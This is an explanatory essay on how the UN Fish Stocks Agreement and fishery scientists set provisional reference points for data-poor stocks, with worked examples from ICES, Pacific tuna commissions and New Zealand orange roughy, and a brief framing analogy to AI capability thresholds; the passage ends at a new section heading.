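# Provisional reference points for fish stocks with poor or no data, and whether AI capability thresholds could work the same way

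## What the Fish Stocks Agreement requires when information is poor

In fisheries management, a reference point is a value, such as a weight of fish in the sea, against which managers judge the condition of a fishery. Some reference points mark a danger and others a goal. A stock is the population of one species in one area that scientists assess and governments manage as a unit. Scientists normally calculate a stock's reference points from years of data, but for many stocks the data do not exist. Managers then use provisional reference points, which are based on poor information, often an analogy or a rule of thumb, and which they intend to revise. Companies and legislators are in a comparable position when they set capability thresholds for AI, which are levels of ability at which agreed safeguards or a halt become due, because they too draw lines before the science of measuring them is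 mature.

The duty to set provisional reference points comes from the Fish Stocks Agreement (United Nations, 1995). The agreement supplements the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea. It covers straddling stocks, which live both in a coastal state's waters and on the neighbouring high seas, and highly migratory stocks, such as tuna and swordfish. No country can manage either kind alone. The treaty entered into force in December 2001 and had 95 parties in June 2026. Article 42 forbids reservations, so no party could exempt itself from a provision when it joined. The rule for poor information is paragraph 6 of Annex II, and it owes much of its force to Article 6, on the precautionary approach.

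### What a stock assessment estimates

Scientists can't count the fish in a sea, so they estimate, mostly by fitting a population model to catch records, research surveys and samples of fish ages or lengths. The two main results are the biomass, the total weight of fish in the stock (or the spawning biomass, the weight of its mature fish), and the fishing mortality, F, the rate at which fish die from fishing. Natural mortality, M, covers deaths from all other causes. F and M are continuous rates, not percentages, so an F of 0.24 would remove about 21% of the fish in a year if nothing else killed any. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) gives governments scientific catch advice for the Northeast Atlantic. According to its *Advice on fishing opportunities* (2022), F is the only variable that managers control directly, and they influence the size of the stock only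 through it.

A stock that nobody fishes settles around its unfished biomass, B0, where births and growth just replace deaths. When fishing reduces the stock, the survivors compete less for food and space, and the stock produces a surplus that boats can take without shrinking it further. In the Schaefer model, one of the simplest in use, the yearly surplus is r × B × (1 − B/B0), where B is the current biomass and r is the stock's maximum growth rate.

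Suppose an invented stock has a B0 of 100,000 tonnes and an r of 0.4 a year. Its surplus is largest at a biomass of 50,000 tonnes, where it is 0.4 × 50,000 × 0.5, or 10,000 tonnes. That is the maximum sustainable yield (MSY), the largest average catch that boats can take indefinitely. The biomass that produces it, BMSY, is 50,000 tonnes, and the corresponding fishing mortality, FMSY, is 10,000 divided by 50,000, or 0.2. The surplus is 6,400 tonnes at both 80,000 and 20,000 tonnes, but boats would have to fish four times as hard to take it from the smaller stock. If managers believe the stock is at 50,000 tonnes when it is actually at 20,000, and allow a yearly catch of 10,000 tonnes, the catch exceeds the surplus by 3,600 tonnes in the first year and by more each year after that. In the fourth year, fewer than 10,000 tonnes are left to catch.

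Reference points are meant to prevent that sort of error. A limit reference point is a value that management should have only a very low risk of crossing. A target reference point is the value management aims for on average. For the invented stock, managers might set a biomass target of 60,000 tonnes and a limit of 20,000 tonnes. That limit is 20% of the unfished biomass, a common default.

*The Development and Diversity of Reference Points*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), recounts that many fishery commissions aimed for MSY in the 1960s and 1970s, with bad results. Fleets overshot FMSY while catch rates were still high, and cutting them back afterwards was economically painful. In years when few young fish joined the stock, taking the predicted MSY meant fishing well above FMSY. FAO concluded that FMSY serves better as a limit than as a target. Fishing below FMSY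 reduces the catch fairly little. At two-thirds of FMSY, the invented stock would still yield about 8,900 tonnes a year, from a biomass of 67,000 tonnes.

FAO also warned that reference points are known only approximately even where scientists have a model, and that in practice their values are often arbitrary. It thought it would be unusual to estimate to within 20% the fishing effort that gives MSY. So a provisional reference point differs from an ordinary one in degree, and the treaty separates good information from poor even though the quality of information varies continuously.

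Northern hake and lesser-spotted dogfish illustrate the two ends of that continuum. For northern hake, a well-studied stock, ICES (2025) gives an FMSY of 0.24, with a range of 0.147 to 0.37 within which long-term yield falls by no more than 5%. For lesser-spotted dogfish, a small shark, in the waters west of Britain and around Ireland, ICES lists the biomass limit as "not defined" and instead uses a trigger of 1.4 times the lowest survey value on record.

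### Paragraph 6, clause by clause

The paragraph applies where "information for determining reference points for a fishery is poor or absent". A fishery with flawless landing records still meets this condition if nobody can estimate biomass or FMSY from them. Where information is adequate, Article 6(3)(b) already obliges states to determine reference points for each stock. Together the two provisions cover every fishery under the treaty, so a state must have some kind of reference point however little it knows about a stock.

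When information is poor, Annex II requires provisional reference points to be set. This duty falls on states, because Article 6(3)(b) requires them to apply the Annex II guidelines, which they often do through regional fisheries organisations. Annex II is less clear about how good the number has to be. Paragraph 1 defines a precautionary reference point as an estimate from "an agreed scientific procedure". If a provisional point is a kind of precautionary point, as its place in the Annex suggests, then a figure that ministers reach by bargaining does not meet the definition, even if it is cautious. Norris (2009), in *The Application of Reference Point Management in WCPO Tuna Fisheries*, a paper on the western and central Pacific, described a more relaxed standard, under which the first values may come from less rigorous modelling or from similar species or fisheries.

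Under the paragraph's second sentence, provisional reference points "may" be set by analogy to "similar and better-known stocks". Analogy is optional, so a state may instead work from catch records, surveys or the lengths of fish. *United Nations Fish Stocks Agreement*, a UN guide by Swan from November 2024, reports that where reliable numbers were missing, some states have looked for sustainable exploitation rates in other biological or qualitative information and added precautionary considerations. Since the agreement expressly permits analogy, a fishing nation cannot reject a provisional limit merely because the evidence behind it comes from other stocks.

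The last sentence requires "enhanced monitoring" of the fishery. Enhanced must mean more than usual, and Annex I already obliges states to collect catch and effort data for ordinary fisheries, so a fleet that files only its normal logbooks has probably not met the standard. The stated purpose of the monitoring is to enable revision of the provisional points as better information arrives. Data that could never change the reference point would not serve that purpose, however much was collected.

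Article 6(5) contains a second duty of enhanced monitoring. It applies when the status of a stock is "of concern", whether or not information is poor, and it explicitly requires states to revise their conservation and management measures "regularly in the light of new information". Paragraph 6 has no such requirement. Read strictly, it obliges states only to set a provisional value and to monitor the fishery so that the value can be revised. The duty to revise has to come from Article 6(3)(b), which requires reference points to rest on the best scientific information available. Once better information exists, a provisional value that does not reflect it no longer meets that requirement.

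### How binding it is

The treaty's drafters chose their verbs with some care. Several subjects appear twice, with a weak verb in the Annex and a strong one in Article 6.

| What states do | Verb | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Set provisional reference points when information is poor or absent | shall | Annex II, para. 6 |
| Derive them by analogy to similar, better-known stocks | may | Annex II, para. 6 |
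| Monitor the fishery more closely | shall | Annex II, para. 6 |
| Give each stock its own reference points | should; shall | Annex II, para. 3; Article 6(3)(b) |
| Use reference points to trigger action agreed in advance | shall | Annex II, para. 4 |
| Keep the risk of crossing a limit very low | shall | Annex II, para. 5 |
| Act once a stock has crossed a limit | should; shall, without delay | Annex II, para. 5; Article 6(4) |
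| Treat FMSY as the minimum standard for limits | should | Annex II, para. 7 |
| Keep F at or below FMSY where a stock is not overfished | shall | Annex II, para. 7 |

Norris argued for reading Annex II as guidance rather than obligation because, although it belongs to a binding agreement, it consists of "guidelines" and relies heavily on the word "should". State practice gave this reading some support. Of the five other regional organisations that Norris reviewed in 2009, none used an explicit MSY measure as a limit, while three used one as a target. The argument is reasonable for the sentence that makes FMSY the minimum standard for limits. It is weaker for paragraph 7 as a whole, since the next sentence contains a "shall". It fails for paragraph 6 because both duties there are worded as mandatory.

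States must apply the Annex even though it is labelled "guidelines", because Article 6(3)(b) obliges them to and Article 48 makes the annexes an integral part of the treaty. Swan writes that limit and target points "must be stock-specific", which is stronger than the Annex's wording and is right only if the Annex is read together with Article 6. That seems the better way to read the two texts, though Swan's guide cannot settle the matter because it disclaims any authority to interpret the treaty.

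Article 48 also makes the Annex easier to change than the rest of the treaty, evidently because the drafters expected the science of reference points to change faster than the law of the sea. The parties can revise the Annex by consensus at a meeting, on scientific and technical grounds, and the revision takes effect on the day they adopt it unless they choose another date. Without consensus, they must use the amendment procedure of Article 45, which requires half the parties to favour a conference and two-thirds to ratify the result.

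### What the surrounding provisions add

Article 6(2) contains the general principle behind paragraph 6. States must be more cautious when information is "uncertain, unreliable or inadequate", and they may not use a lack of information as a reason for postponing measures. Managers who gave a poorly known stock the average limit of ten well-studied stocks would be applying the same caution to both, but Article 6(2) requires more for the poorly known one. A provisional value should therefore include some margin for the chance that the analogy between the stocks is wrong, although the treaty does not specify how large.

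Under paragraph 4 of the Annex, a reference point must also trigger action that the parties have agreed beforehand, and management strategies must include measures for when a stock is approaching the point and for after it has reached it. Norris gives an example that needs no estimate of biomass. A fishery takes its average catch per unit of effort between 1985 and 1995 as the target. A fall to 70% of that average serves as an early warning, and managers respond with severe cuts in fishing. The limit is 50%, below which they may close the fishery. A fleet with only logbooks could run such a scheme, so poor information doesn't justify having no plan. However, catch rates can mislead because they depend on where boats go and what gear they carry, and they can stay high while the stock shrinks.

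Two other requirements are much harder to meet without data. Paragraph 5 calls for a "very low" risk of exceeding limits but gives no figure. ICES uses 5% for the stocks it can model, and the commission for Antarctic waters, according to Norris's table, aimed for less than 10% over 35 years. If nobody has estimated a stock's biomass, neither risk can be calculated directly from the data. Paragraph 7 is harder still, because it makes FMSY the minimum standard for limits, and often nobody can calculate FMSY for a fishery in the situation of paragraph 6. The sensible reading of paragraphs 6 and 7 together is that a provisional limit on fishing mortality stands in for FMSY and should be no looser than the best available guess at it. This is why scientists use proxies, which are quantities they can estimate in place of ones they cannot.

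A borrowed value is also in some tension with paragraph 3, which says reference points should be stock-specific. It is specific only in that managers apply it to one stock, since the evidence for it comes from others. The drafters appear to have accepted this as temporary, with enhanced monitoring allowing managers to revise the value later.

### What the text leaves open

The Agreement does not specify who decides that information is poor. Every state has an interest in that decision, since a country with a large fleet may prefer to call an old and generous assessment adequate. In the Northeast Atlantic, ICES sorts stocks by the information available, so the decision is at least partly independent of those who fish. Elsewhere, the decision depends on how much weight a regional organisation gives to its scientists.

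The Annex contains no test of similarity either. The closest it comes is paragraph 3, which lists what reference points should take into account: the reproductive capacity and resilience of the stock, the characteristics of the fisheries that exploit it, other sources of mortality and the major uncertainties. Two stocks that match on all of these are clearly similar, but the list does not help much in the usual case, where they match on only some. Several of these factors will also be unknown for a poorly known stock, so judging similarity requires some of the same information that managers lacked when they turned to an analogy.

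The Agreement sets no date for revising provisional reference points, which are to be revised "as improved information becomes available". If that information never comes, they can stay in place indefinitely, whereas temporary emergency measures under Article 6(7) have to end. For stocks that ICES knows well, its *Advice on fishing opportunities (2023)* (2024) treats MSY reference points as valid for generally up to five to ten years, because predators, prey and climate all change in the meantime. It would be odd to keep a provisional reference point, which is a guess, for longer than a calculated one. But monitoring costs money, and Article 3(3) calls for due consideration of developing states' capacity in their own waters, so in practice the poorest fisheries may wait longest for a revision.

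Paragraph 6 does not limit revision to tightening, and "improved information" may show that a stock is in better shape than assumed. Article 6(6), on new and exploratory fisheries, supports the view that limits may also be loosened, provided the data come first. It requires states to adopt cautious catch and effort limits as soon as possible and keep them until the data allow an assessment, after which the new measures "shall, if appropriate, allow for the gradual development of the fisheries". Article 6(2) suggests a similar order for provisional points. If states must be more cautious when information is worse, then they may relax a limit when the uncertainty has shrunk, but a single encouraging survey that leaves the uncertainty as wide as before is a poor reason to do so. This is an inference from the structure of Article 6, and a state that wanted a larger quota could dispute it.

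### How many stocks are data-limited

ICES sorts the stocks it advises on into six categories according to the information available. The definitions below are shortened from ICES's own. The examples, except for the Norway lobster, come from ICES's list of its 2026 assessments.

| Category | What scientists have | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A full quantitative assessment with a forecast | Northeast Atlantic mackerel |
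| 2 | An assessment that ICES treats as showing trends only, or a simple biomass model without simulation testing | Brill in the North Sea and English Channel |
| 3 | A survey or other index that shows trends reliably | Eastern Baltic cod |
| 4 | A catch series reliable enough to approximate MSY, or inferred abundance | Some stocks of Norway lobster |
| 5 | Landings only, or a short catch series | Irish Sea haddock |
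| 6 | Negligible landings, or minor amounts of bycatch | Rockall cod |

Around 60% of the more than 260 stocks for which ICES provides advice, or over 150 stocks, are in the lower, data-limited categories, according to Amaro, Andrade Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) in *Workshop on the Development of Quantitative Assessment Methodologies based on Life-history traits*. The Northeast Atlantic has some of the longest-running fisheries research in the world, so the share is unlikely to be lower in other regions.

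The share of stocks that are data-limited depends on a definition that ICES has not settled. Amaro and colleagues count categories 2 to 6, and the ICES *Working Group on the Assessment of Demersal Stocks in the North Sea* likewise refers to data-limited, "category 2+" stocks. The 2022 advice document counts only categories 3 to 6, although it also describes category 2 methods as part of its data-limited framework. On the narrower definition, the share would be below 60%. The biomass models now used for category 2 stocks do produce reference points for biomass and fishing mortality, but with wide uncertainty. The treaty leaves open whether information on such stocks is "poor" in the sense of paragraph 6.

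ICES applies the precautionary approach of Annex II to all its advice, including advice on stocks that never reach the high seas and so lie outside the treaty's scope, such as plaice in the western English Channel. These plaice are in category 3 because scientists who tried to build a full assessment model for them in 2024 found the data and assumptions too uncertain to rely on. Plaice in the eastern Channel are in category 1, and plaice off the west of Ireland are in category 6. The western Channel therefore has a better-known stock of the same species nearby, but it is harder to establish whether fish in the two areas grow, breed and die at the same rates. A limit borrowed from the eastern stock would be reliable only if they do.

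## Borrowing limits from better-known stocks

How hard boats can safely fish depends on how quickly a stock replaces what they take. To estimate that from a stock's own data, scientists need records from years when it was large and years when it was small, which data-limited stocks rarely have. They may instead borrow a whole limit from other stocks, such as a fixed percentage of the unfished biomass, or take a ratio that holds across many species and multiply it by something they can measure. If the record is long enough, they can also use the stock's own history.

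### Caddy's rules of thumb

Three years after the Fish Stocks Agreement, the FAO biologist John Caddy made the case for simple limits in *A Short Review of Precautionary Reference Points* (Caddy 1998), a paper for a workshop on Pacific tuna. He argued that scarce data make precaution more necessary, even if the limits have to be partly empirical. He also thought that even a carefully calculated limit achieves nothing if the industry has not agreed to act when the fishery reaches it, or if nobody detects infringements.

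In a companion paper, *Deciding on Precautionary Management Measures for a Stock*, Caddy (1998) wrote that rules of thumb can succeed only inside a harvest law, now usually called a harvest control rule, with prompt responses that managers and industry have negotiated beforehand. His example was a traffic light system with five tests, including whether fishing mortality exceeds a set fraction of natural mortality and whether biomass is below 20% of its unfished level. The first failed test caps the catch at 75% of MSY. Further failures lower the cap to 60%, 40% and 20%, and the fifth closes the fishery. For a stock with an MSY of 10,000 tonnes, a skipper would know in advance that three failed tests limit the total catch to 4,000 tonnes.

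In the version published in 1999, Caddy suggested a lopsided response. Good news would raise a quota by no more than 20% in a year, while bad news would cut it by at least 40%, so it would take at least three good years to reverse the cut from one bad year.

The design has two weaknesses. The caps are fractions of MSY, so managers still need a rough figure for MSY. Scientists who know little about a stock will also often guess FMSY from natural mortality, and an error in natural mortality then makes several tests wrong at once. Caddy hoped that dangerous fishing would trip at least one test, which is plausible only if the tests don't all depend on the same guess.

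### Three levels for Pacific tuna

Thirteen years later, the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission, which manages the region's tuna, commissioned Australian government scientists to study limits. *Identification of candidate limit reference points for the key target species* (Preece, Hillary and Davies, 2011) proposed a hierarchy in which the limit depends on what scientists know.

| Level | What scientists know well | Limit on fishing mortality | Limit on spawning biomass |
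|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steepness | FMSY | Spawning biomass at MSY |
| 2 | Natural mortality, age at maturity and the ages that the gear catches, but not steepness | The rate that leaves 40% of spawning potential per recruit | 20% of unfished |
| 3 | Too little of the basic biology for level 2 | None | 20% of unfished |

Steepness is the share of unfished recruitment (young fish joining the stock) that remains when spawning biomass is at 20% of its unfished level. At that level, a stock with a steepness of 0.7 still produces, on average, 70% as many recruits as it would if unfished. In the standard model, steepness ranges from 0.2, where recruitment falls in proportion to spawning biomass, to 1, where it does not fall at all.

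The same model shows why steepness is so hard to estimate. Recruitment, as a share of its unfished level, is 4hs / (1 − h + (5h − 1)s), where h is steepness and s is spawning biomass as a share of its unfished level. At half the unfished biomass, recruitment is 90% of its unfished level if steepness is 0.7 and 97% if steepness is 0.9. Recruitment commonly varies from year to year by much more than that difference, so data from a half-fished stock can hardly distinguish the two values. The difference is easier to see at 20% of unfished biomass, where recruitment is 70% or 90%, but a stock that small is already badly depleted.

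However, the limit is very sensitive to the difference. In a model that Preece and colleagues built to resemble yellowfin tuna, increasing steepness from 0.7 to 0.9 raised FMSY from 0.37 to 0.59 and lowered the spawning biomass at MSY from 28% to 18% of the unfished level.

The best evidence about steepness, and so about safe limits, comes from stocks that fell a long way through overfishing and then recovered, preferably more than once. Yellowfin and bigeye in the western and central Pacific had only declined since industrial fishing began, a pattern scientists call a one-way trip, so they provided little of this evidence.

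Scientists can fit a model to a one-way trip, but it tends to overestimate steepness, which is the more dangerous error. Preece and colleagues cite simulations in which the estimated steepness was close to 1 when the true value was much lower. They also list two 2010 assessments of Indian Ocean swordfish, one with steepness estimates of 0.61 and 0.68 and the other with an estimate of 0.98.

Specialists also disagree about what to assume instead. Some assessments in the eastern Pacific set steepness to 1. Critics replied that any value should be treated as possible, because the relationship between spawners and young is unknown. Others argued that precaution requires assuming recruitment proportional to spawning biomass, a steepness of 0.2. Taken literally, that would rule out fishing, because such a stock produces no surplus. Even assessments with plenty of data borrow this number from other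 stocks. Most tuna assessments, for example, use values from about 0.55 to 0.95, partly because a 1999 study of many species often found averages of 0.7 or higher.

Level 2 avoids steepness by following a single young fish through its life. Scientists calculate how much it would add to the spawning biomass over its lifetime without fishing, and then find the fishing mortality at which that amount falls to 40%. Suppose natural mortality is 0.2 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, fish become mature and catchable at the same age and then stop growing. Without fishing, a mature fish lives for another 1/0.2, or five, years on average. An F of 0.3 raises total mortality to 0.5 and shortens that to two years, which is 40% of five, so the limit is 0.3. For real fish it would be lower, because old fish are heavier and fishing leaves fewer of them. It would be lower again if boats caught the fish before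 they matured. (In places Preece and colleagues describe this as a 40% reduction, but in their equation 40% is what remains.)

They considered a fishing rate that would leave only 30%, which fitted the 20% biomass limit better. But the 30% rate exceeds FMSY when steepness is below 0.78, while the 40% rate does so only below 0.65, so they chose the more cautious 40% rate for yellowfin and bigeye. Even that rate would eventually drive a very unproductive stock, with a steepness below about 0.38, to collapse.

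For skipjack tuna, the biology was too uncertain for level 2. Boats catch skipjack at about the age when they mature, so small errors in the age at maturity can greatly change the limit on fishing mortality. When Preece and colleagues raised the age at which half the fish are mature from six months to nine, the limit fell by more than half. They therefore recommended level 3. Its drawback is that the warning comes late, because a biomass limit shows whether a stock is already too small but not whether boats are currently fishing it too hard.

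All three levels require an estimate of current spawning biomass relative to the unfished level, which normally takes a full assessment. The hierarchy therefore helps where scientists can measure a stock but not its productivity, and is of little use for a fishery with only landing records.

### Where the 20% comes from

Preece and colleagues trace the default to a 1983 study by Beddington and Cooke, who chose 20% of unfished spawning biomass as the point at which a drop in recruitment might start to show. They also set a limit on risk of less than a 10% chance that the stock would fall below that point over 20 years. A 1994 study by Myers supported 20% as a threshold for productive stocks. The International Whaling Commission, the commission for Antarctic waters, Australia and New Zealand all came to use it.

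The 20% limit began as a judgement about when damage would become noticeable. Nobody had measured a point at which stocks collapse, and there may not be one. A 2008 review of best practice for Australia described the risk as changing smoothly with biomass, and recommended a limit of 30% because 20% is too low for unproductive stocks.

Preece and colleagues had a good technical reason to prefer 20% where steepness is unknown, because estimates of how far a stock has fallen change little with the steepness that scientists assume. But the effect of being at 20% depends heavily on the stock's true steepness. By definition, a stock at that level still produces 90% as many young as it would if unfished when its steepness is 0.9, but only 40% when its steepness is 0.4. The default is therefore not equally safe for every stock. It is reasonable for tuna, which seem to be fairly productive, and much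 worse for a slow-growing shark.

Other commissions have been no more systematic. Taylor, Miller and Duprey (2024), in *A Review of Objectives, Reference Points, and Performance Indicators*, compared the five tuna commissions and found that only the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission had a scientific description of its choice of limit. The other four commissions' limits appeared to reflect their history, culture and policy. The Pacific Islands Forum Fisheries Agency, which advises island states, concluded that no reference point should be a blanket default for the tuna of the western and central Pacific. That is sound in principle, but a commission that rejects defaults can easily end up with no limit.

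### Albacore, billfish and the Indian Ocean

The Pacific commission's scientific committee recommended the hierarchy in 2011. It placed bigeye and yellowfin at level 2 and the other key species at level 3, according to *Evaluation of stock status of south Pacific albacore, bigeye, skipjack, and yellowfin* (Harley, Berger and colleagues, 2012). No stock qualified for level 1.

The committee also left open whether "unfished" biomass means the long-run average without fishing or the biomass that the stock would have today if nobody had fished it. Harley and colleagues preferred the second definition, because recruitment in several stocks had drifted away from its long-run average. Preece and colleagues had warned that if recruitment is low because fishing has removed the spawners, calculating unfished biomass from recent recruitment gives too low a figure and makes the stock look less depleted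 than it is.

Harley and colleagues disagreed with Preece and colleagues about South Pacific albacore and striped marlin, arguing that new studies of growth and reproduction had made the biology of both stocks at least as certain as that of bigeye. They therefore considered a limit on fishing mortality just as appropriate for these stocks. They acknowledged some reasons for caution, since male and female albacore grow differently and the ages of striped marlin that the gear catches were hard to estimate in the assessment.

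The disagreement mattered because level 3 has no limit on fishing mortality. Harley and colleagues projected the stocks to 2021 at the fishing levels of the time. If recruitment stayed at its recent average, albacore had a 5% chance of being below 20% of its long-run unfished biomass. It also had a 34% chance of being fished harder than the 40% rate allows, a risk managers would have missed if they looked only at biomass.

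For bigeye, the exact limit mattered less than the assumption about recruitment, which a borrowed limit does not settle. The chance of falling below 20% was 4% if recruitment stayed at its recent high average and 44% if it followed the long-term relationship with spawning biomass.

By 2021 the commission had a limit for its main tunas, set at 20% of the biomass each stock would have today without fishing, but none for billfish such as marlin and swordfish. Brouwer and Hamer (2021), in *Appropriate LRPs for Southwest Pacific Ocean Striped Marlin and Other Billfish*, proposed adding two levels to the hierarchy. Level 4 would use limits on catch rates, for stocks with a catch-rate index that reliably follows biomass. Level 5 would use fishing-mortality benchmarks derived from life history, for stocks with very little data.

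Brouwer and Hamer suggested using the tuna limit as an interim measure for striped marlin and swordfish in the southwest Pacific. This is analogy in the sense of the Fish Stocks Agreement. They reasoned that the two species are comparable to tunas in growth, maximum age, natural mortality and age at maturity, though swordfish are somewhat less productive. They saw no clear basis for a looser biological limit just because boats catch a species by accident. Managers may accept a higher risk of crossing the limit for such a species, but they should be explicit about it.

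The Indian Ocean Tuna Commission instead bases its limits on MSY. For swordfish, they are 0.4 times BMSY and 1.4 times FMSY. Where its scientists cannot estimate MSY values robustly, the commission's 2015 resolution sets fallback limits of 20% of unfished biomass and the corresponding fishing mortality. In the Schaefer model, where BMSY is half of B0, the ordinary and fallback biomass limits are identical. In the yellowfin-like model, 0.4 times BMSY would be only about 7% to 11% of unfished spawning biomass, so the fallback is roughly two to three times as strict, as Article 6(2) of the treaty would suggest when information is worse. The ordinary limit on fishing mortality is harder to defend, because 1.4 times FMSY is looser than FMSY, which Annex II treats as the minimum standard.

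### Limits from natural mortality

Sometimes scientists know little about a stock except roughly how fast its fish die of natural causes (M). That rate is still useful because a species whose fish die young has to reproduce quickly to persist, so it can usually withstand heavier fishing. In 1971 John Gulland proposed the simplest version of this idea, that FMSY equals M. In the Schaefer model BMSY is half of B0, so MSY is then 0.5 × M × B0. New Zealand often used M as a limit when scientists couldn't derive one from a model, according to FAO's *A Brief Classification of LRPs and their Applicability in Information-limited Situations*, a chapter of Caddy's review.

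Several authors found F = M too optimistic, especially for short-lived fish. In 1992 Patterson proposed half of M for small open-water species. Caddy proposed a ratio of F to M that declines as M rises. He drew a line from a long-lived predator, with an M of 0.1 and a ratio of 0.9, to a small open-water fish, with an M of 1.25 and a ratio of 0.5, and admitted that he could have picked other starting points. His results need checking before use, because for an M of 0.2 his table gives a limit of 0.161, his formula as printed gives 0.188, and a straight line through his two starting points gives 0.173.

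Two later studies have more evidence behind them. An ICES workshop (ICES, 2016) simulated the F = M rule for stocks with very limited information, such as some shellfish, and reported that fishing at three quarters of M lowered the risk of falling below the biomass threshold and made catches steadier. In *Linking fishing mortality reference points to life history traits*, Zhou and colleagues (2012) compared reference points with life history in 245 species. On average, FMSY was 0.87M for bony fish and 0.41M for sharks and their relatives.

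The table applies each rule to a stock with an M of 0.2 and a catchable biomass of 10,000 tonnes at the start of the year. Some fish die of natural causes before they can be caught, so the catch is F/(F + M) × (1 − e^−(F + M)) × biomass. The calculation ignores growth and new recruits during the year.

| Rule | Limit on F | Catch in the year (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| F = M | 0.200 | 1,650 |
| 0.87M, the average for bony fish | 0.174 | 1,450 |
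| Caddy's table | 0.161 | 1,350 |
| 0.75M, from the ICES simulations | 0.150 | 1,270 |
| 0.5M, for small open-water fish | 0.100 | 860 |
| 0.41M, the average for sharks and relatives | 0.082 | 710 |

These numbers estimate different quantities. The 0.87 is an average, so as a limit it would be too high for something like half of all bony fish. The 0.75 includes a margin for risk. Zhou and colleagues also calculated a more cautious rate from the lifetime output of single recruits, which was about 15% below FMSY, or roughly 0.74M for bony fish. Because two quite different methods give nearly the same rate, three quarters of M looks like a defensible provisional limit for a bony fish with no better information, but for a shark it would be nearly twice the average FMSY.

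All of these rules set the limit in proportion to M, so if the estimate of M is twice the true value, the limit is also twice what it should be. M is among the hardest quantities in fisheries to measure, and scientists often infer it from the age of the oldest fish or copy it from another species. ICES has a version of F = M that uses the lengths of fish in the catch, and it belongs with the survey-based rules.

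### Limits from the stock's own past

If spawning biomass once fell to a certain level and then recovered, the stock can evidently survive that level, and managers can set the limit there. Caddy suggested choosing cut-offs from years in which a fishery went from good to bad, reasoning that people who remember such a year may readily agree not to repeat it. Brouwer and Hamer list several such limits for billfish, some in biomass and some in catch rates. For catch rates, they require that the index has fallen to an undesirable level and then risen again. A relative index is enough, so managers don't need to know the unfished biomass, and the limit is specific to the stock, as preferred in Annex II.

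The method depends heavily on how long the record is. Suppose a stock had an unfished biomass of 100,000 tonnes, but surveys began only after heavy fishing had reduced it to about 15,000. If it has since moved between 12,000 and 18,000 tonnes, the lowest level from which it recovered is 12,000. Managers would then treat a stock that has lost more than 80% of its biomass as normal. If the surveys instead covered only the early years, when biomass varied between 80,000 and 90,000 tonnes, a limit of 80,000 would lead managers to close the fishery while the stock was still healthy.

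If a stock has only declined, its lowest biomass is its latest, and there is no recovery on which to base a limit. If managers drop the requirement of a recovery and update the minimum each year, the limit falls with the stock. Where a stock has recovered only once, the recovery may have depended on a few unusually good years for young fish, so a second isn't guaranteed.

### How the analogy failed for orange roughy

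Orange roughy live mostly between 700 and 1,500 metres down, and New Zealand boats began catching them commercially in 1979. Managers had to set limits before anyone had worked out how old the fish were. In case studies for FAO, Annala, Clark and colleagues recount that scientists assumed an M of 0.10, which they thought was conservative because 0.2 was common for species of the shallower continental shelf. Ageing studies then showed that orange roughy can live for more than 100 years, and from 1989 scientists used an M of 0.04 to 0.05. The assumed age at maturity rose from 5 years in 1987 to 33 or 34 in 1994.

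Under Gulland's formula, boats can take 5% of the unfished biomass every year if M is 0.10, or 2.25% if M is 0.045. Annala and colleagues put the sustainable rate at 1% to 2%, so a correct M would have removed most of the error.

It would not have removed the whole error in the catch. On the Chatham Rise, the largest fishing ground, scientists estimated the unfished biomass in 1986 at 935,000 tonnes, and Gulland's formula gave a yield of 46,750 tonnes a year. By 1991 they estimated the yield at 2,200 tonnes. In between, they changed how they calculated biomass from trawl surveys, which more than halved the unfished figure. They also replaced the formula with a method based on the current biomass, and their estimate of that biomass dropped from 33% to 10% of the unfished level in two years. Part of the drop was survey error, and part was real, because catches were far above what the stock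 could produce.

The catch limit came down much more slowly than the estimates. It was 23,787 tonnes in 1991, more than ten times the estimated yield, and did not fall to 8,000 tonnes until 1995. Caddy wanted responses to this kind of situation negotiated in advance.

Annala and colleagues ended optimistically, citing a 2001 assessment that put the northeast Chatham Rise at about 45% of unfished biomass. But *2026 Independent International Review of Orange Roughy Stock Assessment Modelling* (Burch, Dorn and Martell, 2026) reports that a 2025 assessment of a somewhat different area, the east and south Chatham Rise, put the stock at 8% to 18% of unfished biomass. The fishery has existed for about one generation of the fish. M is still highly uncertain, and some assessments fix it at 0.045. New Zealand holds more than 321,000 otoliths, the ear bones used to determine a fish's age, but has aged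 fewer than 4% of them.

The review also shows that a better estimate of M is not always enough. Burch and colleagues used life history to estimate FMSY for orange roughy at about 0.02 to 0.03. The original assumption that M was 0.10, with F = M, would have permitted three to five times that rate. Even with M at 0.045, the estimates are still too high. The average ratio for bony fish, which orange roughy do not follow, gives 0.039, and three quarters of M gives 0.034.

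The original scientists halved the value for shelf species, which is a larger margin than most provisional limits contain. They needed a margin of more than fourfold, but they could not have known that from the information they had, so it would be unfair to call them careless.

### Judging whether two stocks are similar enough

Brouwer and Hamer's four traits (growth, maximum age, natural mortality and age at maturity) are a sensible starting list, but some are more informative than others. Zhou and colleagues found that natural mortality was the best predictor of FMSY, and that growth, body size, maximum age and habitat added little once it was known, partly because these traits are correlated. Taxonomic group does add information. Le Quesne and Jennings (2012) point out in *Predicting species vulnerability with minimal data* that sharks are more sensitive to a given rate of mortality than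 bony fish of the same size. So two stocks should match on taxonomic group and natural mortality before other traits are considered.

The value of M must come from the stock itself, though. In the orange roughy case, scientists guessed the fish's M from a well-known group of species, then compared the fish with that same group. The two were bound to match, so the comparison couldn't test the guess. Reading the ages of a few hundred fish would have exposed the mistake, and it costs little compared with a full assessment.

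A limit can be borrowed from another stock only if the fisheries match as well as the fish. Boats in the western and central Pacific tend to catch yellowfin well before they mature and skipjack at about the age they mature, so the two stocks would withstand different rates of fishing even if their biology were identical.

*Relationships between Common Biological Reference Points Used as Thresholds and Targets* found that how well the usual proxies approximate FMSY depends strongly on steepness, meaning how recruitment responds as a stock shrinks. Scientists were missing this quantity in the first place, and matching stocks on growth and age cannot establish it. A borrowed limit therefore needs some margin even when the match looks excellent.

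Managers can check a borrowed limit by calculating it from several plausible donor stocks, and with several plausible values for each uncertain trait. If the results are close, the choice of donor hardly matters. If they differ by a factor of two, as they did for skipjack when the age at maturity was changed by three months, the analogy is too weak to support that limit. Managers can then adopt the strictest result, or use a cruder limit that does not depend on the uncertain trait.

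## Setting catch limits from catch records alone

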